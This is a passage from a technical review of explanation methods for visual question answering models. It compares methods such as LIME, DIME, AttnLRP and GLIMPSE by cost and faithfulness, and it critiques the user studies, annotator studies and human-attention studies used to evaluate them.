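Three of the five comparisons included Grad-CAM, and it finished near the bottom in all three. AttnLRP did well in all three comparisons that included it, although it was never compared with LXMERT's other explainers. Rollout's results ranged from worst to joint best, so its performance must depend heavily on the model and the test.

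The larger gap is that none of the five papers tests LIME, SHAP, MM-SHAP, DIME or LEMON against AttnLRP, rollout, the relevance updates, Grad-CAM or TAM. The first group appears only in Qin and colleagues' paper, and the second only in the other four. Qin and colleagues and Chefer and colleagues both used LXMERT, but one paper reports drops in a score and the other reports areas under an accuracy curve. Only the first group works on closed models, and these papers don't show how much faithfulness is lost by being limited to those methods.

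Ky and colleagues' 2026 benchmark includes neither LIME nor EMAP. It could have included LIME with several hundred extra model runs per question. EMAP doesn't rank regions or words, so a deletion test can't evaluate it. It is more naturally compared with InterSHAP, as Wenderoth and colleagues did on synthetic and medical data but not on VQA. The benchmark also omits DIME, although DIME's interaction maps are meant to find the effects that the synergy score measures. All five comparisons omit MultiSHAP and FIxLIP, as well as sparse linear models, which rank internal features instead of parts of the input.

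The costs below are for one explanation unless the table says otherwise.

| Method | What it recovers | Access needed | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Regions and words, without interactions | Scores, or many text replies | 800 to 1,000 model runs | Correct on simple image models; beats SHAP on CLIP's image input |
| EMAP | How far a dataset's answers depend on combining image and question | Scores | 250,000 pairings for 500 questions | Falls to near chance on a task that needs both inputs |
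| DIME | Separate maps for single-input and combined effects | Scores | About 160,000 runs with a sample of 100 questions, plus a shared table | Correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with known answers; level with LEMON on LXMERT |
| Sparse linear model | The last-layer features behind an answer | Internal features and training data | Over 72 hours to fit once on VQA 2.0 | Its ImageNet features helped people predict the model's choices |
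| MM-SHAP | Regions, words and each input's share | Scores | 85 masks for 42 units at its default setting | Behind DIME and LEMON on LXMERT |
| MultiSHAP, FIxLIP | Interactions between pairs of units | Scores | About 28,000 runs for MultiSHAP | FIxLIP matched words to pictures in CLIP; no faithfulness comparison on VQA |
| LEMON | Regions, words and each input's importance | Scores | 800 masks | Level with DIME on LXMERT at a much lower cost |
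| Integrated gradients | Regions and words | Gradients | 5 to 20 gradient evaluations | Slightly above random on generative models |
| Grad-CAM | Mainly image regions | Gradients and internal values | One forward and one backward pass | Near the bottom in three comparisons |
| Rollout | Regions and words, the same for every answer | Attention weights | One forward pass | Joint best synergy score; poor on LXMERT |
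| Relevance updates | Regions and words that support the answer | Attention weights and gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Best of six on LXMERT; good on both inputs in generative models |
| AttnLRP | Regions and words, for and against | The whole network | One or two forward passes and one backward pass per target | Joint best synergy score; ahead of rollout on two Qwen models |
| TAM | An image map for each answer token | Final vectors and output weights | No backward pass | Close to random on the synergy score |
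| VTRACE | Regions and words, traced through the reasoning text | Attention weights and internal values | About a quarter of a second per response | First on six benchmarks, in its designers' own test |

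## Whether the explanations help people predict and debug models

Deletion tests compare a ranking with the model's behaviour, but an accurate ranking is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. A simulation test measures what people learn from an explanation. Participants see the explanation and guess the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. If LXMERT answered "wood" for the glass table, "wood" is the correct guess.

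### Guessing LXMERT's answer

*MultiViz* reports a simulation test on VQA 2.0 with three users in each condition. For each of 20 questions, users saw explanations and chose from a list the answer they thought LXMERT had given. One group saw only LIME maps of unimodal importance. Another also saw DIME's interaction maps. A third saw both kinds of map plus the toolkit's displays of last-layer features, which show examples of what each feature responds to and its weight in the sparse layer.

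| What the group saw | Correct guesses | Number out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME maps | 55.0% | 33 |
| LIME and DIME maps | 65.0% | 39 |
| All stages, including the sparse weights | 81.7% | 49 |

A repeat with 100 questions gave 80%, so the 81.7% was probably not due to an easy set of 20 questions. The differences between groups are less certain. Adding the interaction maps led to six more correct guesses, only slightly more than one standard error. The group shown all stages outscored the group shown LIME maps by more than three standard errors, if every guess is independent. But each group's 60 guesses came from three people, so one careful person could raise a group's score considerably.

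Each of these groups saw everything the previous one saw and more, so comparing them can't show whether the sparse weights are useful by themselves or whether any additional clue would have helped.

The study had no group that saw the photograph and question without an explanation. This matters because LXMERT answers about 72% of VQA 2.0 questions correctly, so on a random sample, someone who ignored the explanations and always chose the right answer would predict the model's answer about 72% of the time. The group with LIME maps alone did worse than this. Either the 20 questions included more of LXMERT's mistakes than usual, or the maps led people away from always choosing the right answer, which would have worked better.

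Users may also have scored high with all stages because the explanation hints at the answer. It shows the features with the largest weights for LXMERT's answer, which is the answer the user has to guess. If the examples for "glass" mostly show windows and bottles, a user could choose "glass" without learning what LXMERT used in this photograph.

A stricter test would show users the explanation for one photograph and ask them how the model would answer the same question about an altered version. Suppose the model answers "glass", and the altered photograph has a wooden table in place of the glass one. Users should predict a different answer if the explanation marks the table as the reason for "glass", and the same answer if it marks the bottle. They could not choose between these predictions from the original answer alone.

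The version of *MultiViz* published at CHI 2023, a conference on human-computer interaction, describes the users in more detail. They were unpaid volunteers from outside the researchers' own groups. All had knowledge of machine learning and held or were pursuing a graduate degree in a technical field. They watched a training video before each session. Their scores may not carry over to people who have never seen an attribution map.

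In interviews, users who had all the stages found the feature displays more useful than the maps for 80.0% of the questions, compared with 61.7% for those who saw features and examples but no weights. Users also said they felt much more confident when several stages pointed to the same answer. But the stages aren't independent evidence, since they all explain the same output and some reuse the same LIME and DIME maps.

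The paper reports that adding stages also helped people guess a model's predictions of film genres and video sentiment. The researchers were surprised that interaction maps helped with genres, because they hadn't expected that task to depend much on combining inputs.

### Judging whether the image or the question decided

Lyu and colleagues showed five annotators LXMERT's answers and asked them to judge what had mattered most in producing each one, rather than to guess the answers. The annotators could choose the question alone, the image alone, the combination of the two, or a mixture of single-input and combined effects. They had some background in machine learning but didn't know DIME. Each judged the same 52 questions from VQA 2.0, first with plain LIME explanations and then with DIME's.

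| | LIME | DIME |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.23 | 3.77 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.18 | 0.57 |

If the annotators used all four categories equally often, two of them would choose the same category for about 39% of the questions at an alpha of 0.18 and about 68% at an alpha of 0.57. They would agree on 25% by chance.

However, the annotators always saw LIME's maps first, so they had already studied the question and LXMERT's answer and made one judgement before they saw DIME's. A second look could raise confidence and agreement even without a better explanation. Showing half the annotators DIME first, or showing some of them the LIME maps twice, would have measured this effect.

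The task also suits DIME unusually well because the annotators had to judge the same division that its maps already show. With plain LIME they had to guess, so their disagreement isn't surprising.

More importantly, nobody checked whether the annotators' judgements were right. Lyu and colleagues could have done this by comparing them with the sizes of the two parts of the score. As with the glass table, an interaction map doesn't show how much the interaction contributed to the answer, so it could have misled all five annotators in the same way.

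### A larger study in which the maps didn't help

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) included the control group that *MultiViz* lacked. In the study, 280 crowd workers made 28,000 guesses about a VQA model from 2016, which had attention over image regions and question words but was not a transformer.

Each worker saw a single question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 different photographs. The first 50 were for training and the last 50 for testing. Some workers guessed whether the model would answer correctly, while others guessed its exact answer. During training, some received immediate feedback on whether the model had been right or what it had answered.

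| Accuracy on the test photographs | Will the model be right? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "right", or the model's most common answer overall | 58.3% | 13.4% |
| Guessing the most common answer to each question | – | 31.4% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Fifty examples with feedback therefore made the model much more predictable. Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added one of three explanations:

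- a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without naming the answers
- the model's attention over the image and the question
- a Grad-CAM map for its most likely answer

None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference to either task. This was true whether workers saw explanations alongside feedback throughout, saw them only during training, or had no feedback and saw them only in the test.

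The study could have missed a small benefit from the explanations because its 280 workers, though a large total for a study of this kind, were divided between two tasks and many combinations of feedback and explanation. But feedback improved accuracy by 13 points on one task and 30 on the other, and the explanations produced no comparable improvement.

The workers learned some of the model's habits from feedback, which helps explain the difference. The model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the photograph showed. When asked for the time, it gave answers such as "daytime" instead of reading a clock. It was also bad at counting people and seemed to go by the general layout of the scene. These habits show up over many photographs, and a map for one answer doesn't reveal them. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations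 that weren't there.

The Grad-CAM maps did contain some information about the model's failures. A small network trained to predict failures from the question and general image features was right 65% of the time. Replacing the image features with Grad-CAM maps raised its accuracy to 73%. But this network was trained on two thirds of the dataset's validation questions, far more than the 50 examples each worker saw. People may need much more practice, or a summary of many maps, before they can use the same information.

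These results don't directly contradict those from *MultiViz*, because the two studies differ in almost every part of their design. *MultiViz* tested trained volunteers on varied questions, using LXMERT and explanations that included the model's features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested crowd workers on one repeated question, using an older model and simpler explanations. One of these was Grad-CAM, which later did badly in deletion tests on transformers. For the workers who guessed exact answers, the researchers also paired questions with random photographs. They cite an earlier finding that about 79% of such pairs make no sense, which means that many of the workers were guessing how the model would respond to a question that didn't fit the picture.

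The most important difference between the studies is the comparison group. *MultiViz* shows that people did better with more explanation than with less, while Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether an explanation was better than none. Theirs is the only study here that makes the second comparison, and its results were negative for attention maps and Grad-CAM. There is no comparable evidence here for LIME, DIME or sparse features.

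Both studies suggest that examples help people more than maps of a single answer. Workers improved after seeing the model's behaviour on other photographs, and *MultiViz* users said examples from elsewhere in the dataset were particularly useful. Similar examples also accounted for most of the gain when people named LXMERT's features.

### Locating the cause of a mistake

Someone debugging a model already knows its answer and wants to find out what went wrong. The CHI version of *MultiViz* describes a study of this task on VQA 2.0 and CLEVR, with ten people per dataset. Five used the full toolkit and could request second-order gradient maps for any words in the question. The other five saw only the photograph, the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. All of them assigned each mistake to one of three causes:

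- The model failed to perceive something. In one case, the object detector missed a thin red streak.
- The model matched a word to the wrong part of the picture, such as "creamy" to a piece of carrot.
- The model found the right object and matched it to the right word, but still gave the wrong answer.

This study has a proper control group, and the paper reports that the toolkit helped people classify mistakes consistently. As in the DIME study, though, consistent classifications don't show that people found the true causes.

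The classifications are also weaker evidence about LXMERT than the paper suggests. Of 23 mistakes, the annotators assigned an average of 8.8 to perception, 6.8 to matching and 7.4 to the final prediction. The paper concludes that most of LXMERT's errors come from perception and matching, not from later reasoning. Those two causes account for 68% of the mistakes, but annotators choosing at random among the three causes would have assigned them about 67% on average.

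Even the researchers, who had the full toolkit, attributed LXMERT's colour errors to the wrong stage. Researchers could test the classifications properly by introducing known faults into a working model, for example by deleting a detected object or changing the last layer, and checking whether users identify the right fault.

### Maps that match where people look

Researchers can also compare a map with a record of where people looked when they answered the same question, instead of asking people to use the map. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset of such records, VQA-HAT. People saw a blurred photograph and sharpened the regions they needed to answer the question. The researchers compared the resulting maps with the attention of VQA models of the time and concluded that the models didn't seem to attend to the same regions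 as people.

VQA-MHUG provides maps of people's gaze. *Analysing Human vs. Neural Attention in VQA* (Ma, 2024) compares these maps with the attention of MCAN, a VQA model with attention within and between the image and the question. MCAN can assign attention to rectangular detected regions, but gaze maps have no such boundaries, so Ma also tested smoothed regions and a regular grid. How well the model's attention matches the gaze maps can depend on how it is drawn, even when the attention weights are the same, as they are before and after smoothing.

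Ma's software came from MULAN, a framework that trains VQA models to imitate human attention. After such training, a close match between model and human attention mostly shows that the training worked. It doesn't show that the model's answer depends on the regions it attends to.

A 2025 study compared human maps with explanations of a current type of generative model. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, explained complete answers from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. Like the relevance updates, GLIMPSE multiplies attention weights by their positive gradients and carries the result through the layers. It gives more weight to attention heads that focus on positions with positive gradients, to layers with large gradients and to later layers. This produces an image map Rₜ for every token t of the answer, and GLIMPSE combines them as

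R = Σ βₜRₜ, where βₜ = pₜaₜ / Σ pₖaₖ

Here pₜ is the model's probability for the answer token, and aₜ is the average relevance of the question's tokens to it. Answer tokens therefore contribute less if the model was unsure about them or if the question's tokens had little relevance to them. The calculation takes one backward pass per answer token.

Shen used open-ended VQA-HAT questions that each had attention maps from at least three people, and averaged the maps for each question. The table shows two measures of how well each method matched these averages. Rank correlation compares the maps across the whole image. Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) is the number of standard deviations by which a method's scores exceed its average in the 5% of the image that people attended to most. The last two columns show the areas under the deletion and insertion curves for the first 30% of patches.

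| Map | Rank correlation with people | NSS | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 1.014 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Relevance updates, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.591 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.485 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.267 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Rollout | −0.010 | −0.082 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Relevance updates, all layers | −0.153 | −0.205 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
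| Human attention | – | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

How closely explanations match human attention depends heavily on the explanation method. On the same model, the relevance updates correlate with human attention at −0.153 when they use all the layers and at 0.171 when they use only the last 12. Without the extra weight for later layers, GLIMPSE's NSS falls from 1.014 to −0.210. An earlier paper found a correlation of −0.20 on VQA-HAT and concluded that vision-language models attend to different things than people do. Shen thinks the explanation method may have caused that result, although the two studies used different models and perhaps different questions.

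GLIMPSE's figures may be somewhat optimistic because Shen reports the settings that gave the best results, and tested those settings by how well the maps matched human attention maps in VQA-HAT.

The human maps did better than every explanation method on deletion and insertion, although they were made without looking inside the model. So on average, Qwen2.5-VL's answers depended on the regions people used. Methods that matched people more closely also tended to do better on deletion, with NSS and the deletion area putting 14 of the 15 pairs of methods in the same order. If a model usually answers correctly by using the relevant part of the picture, a map can score well by guessing where the answer is, without explaining the model.

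That guess can still be wrong for a particular answer. In one of Shen's examples, the model is asked "What type of court is this?" and correctly answers that it is a clay tennis court. People had focused on the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. If GLIMPSE is right about the model, a map that matched people perfectly would mark the player and miss the surface and lines that led to the answer. Masking the surface should then change the answer, while masking the player should have almost no effect. Shen acknowledges that a close match with people doesn't guarantee faithfulness, but the only support given for this reading of the example is GLIMPSE's own map.

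The risk is greater when the model is wrong, which is when a developer most needs the explanation. Asked which sex uses the men's restroom shown in another photograph, Qwen2.5-VL answered that it was for both. A person who answers correctly would probably look at the urinals, so a map that matched that person's attention would suggest that the model had used them too. GLIMPSE highlighted the sinks, and Shen concludes that the model had overlooked the feature that mattered. Yet the model's reply gave "urinals and sinks" as its reason. It may have recognised the urinals and drawn the wrong conclusion from them, in which case a developer who followed GLIMPSE's map would try to fix the model's perception when the fault was in its reasoning.
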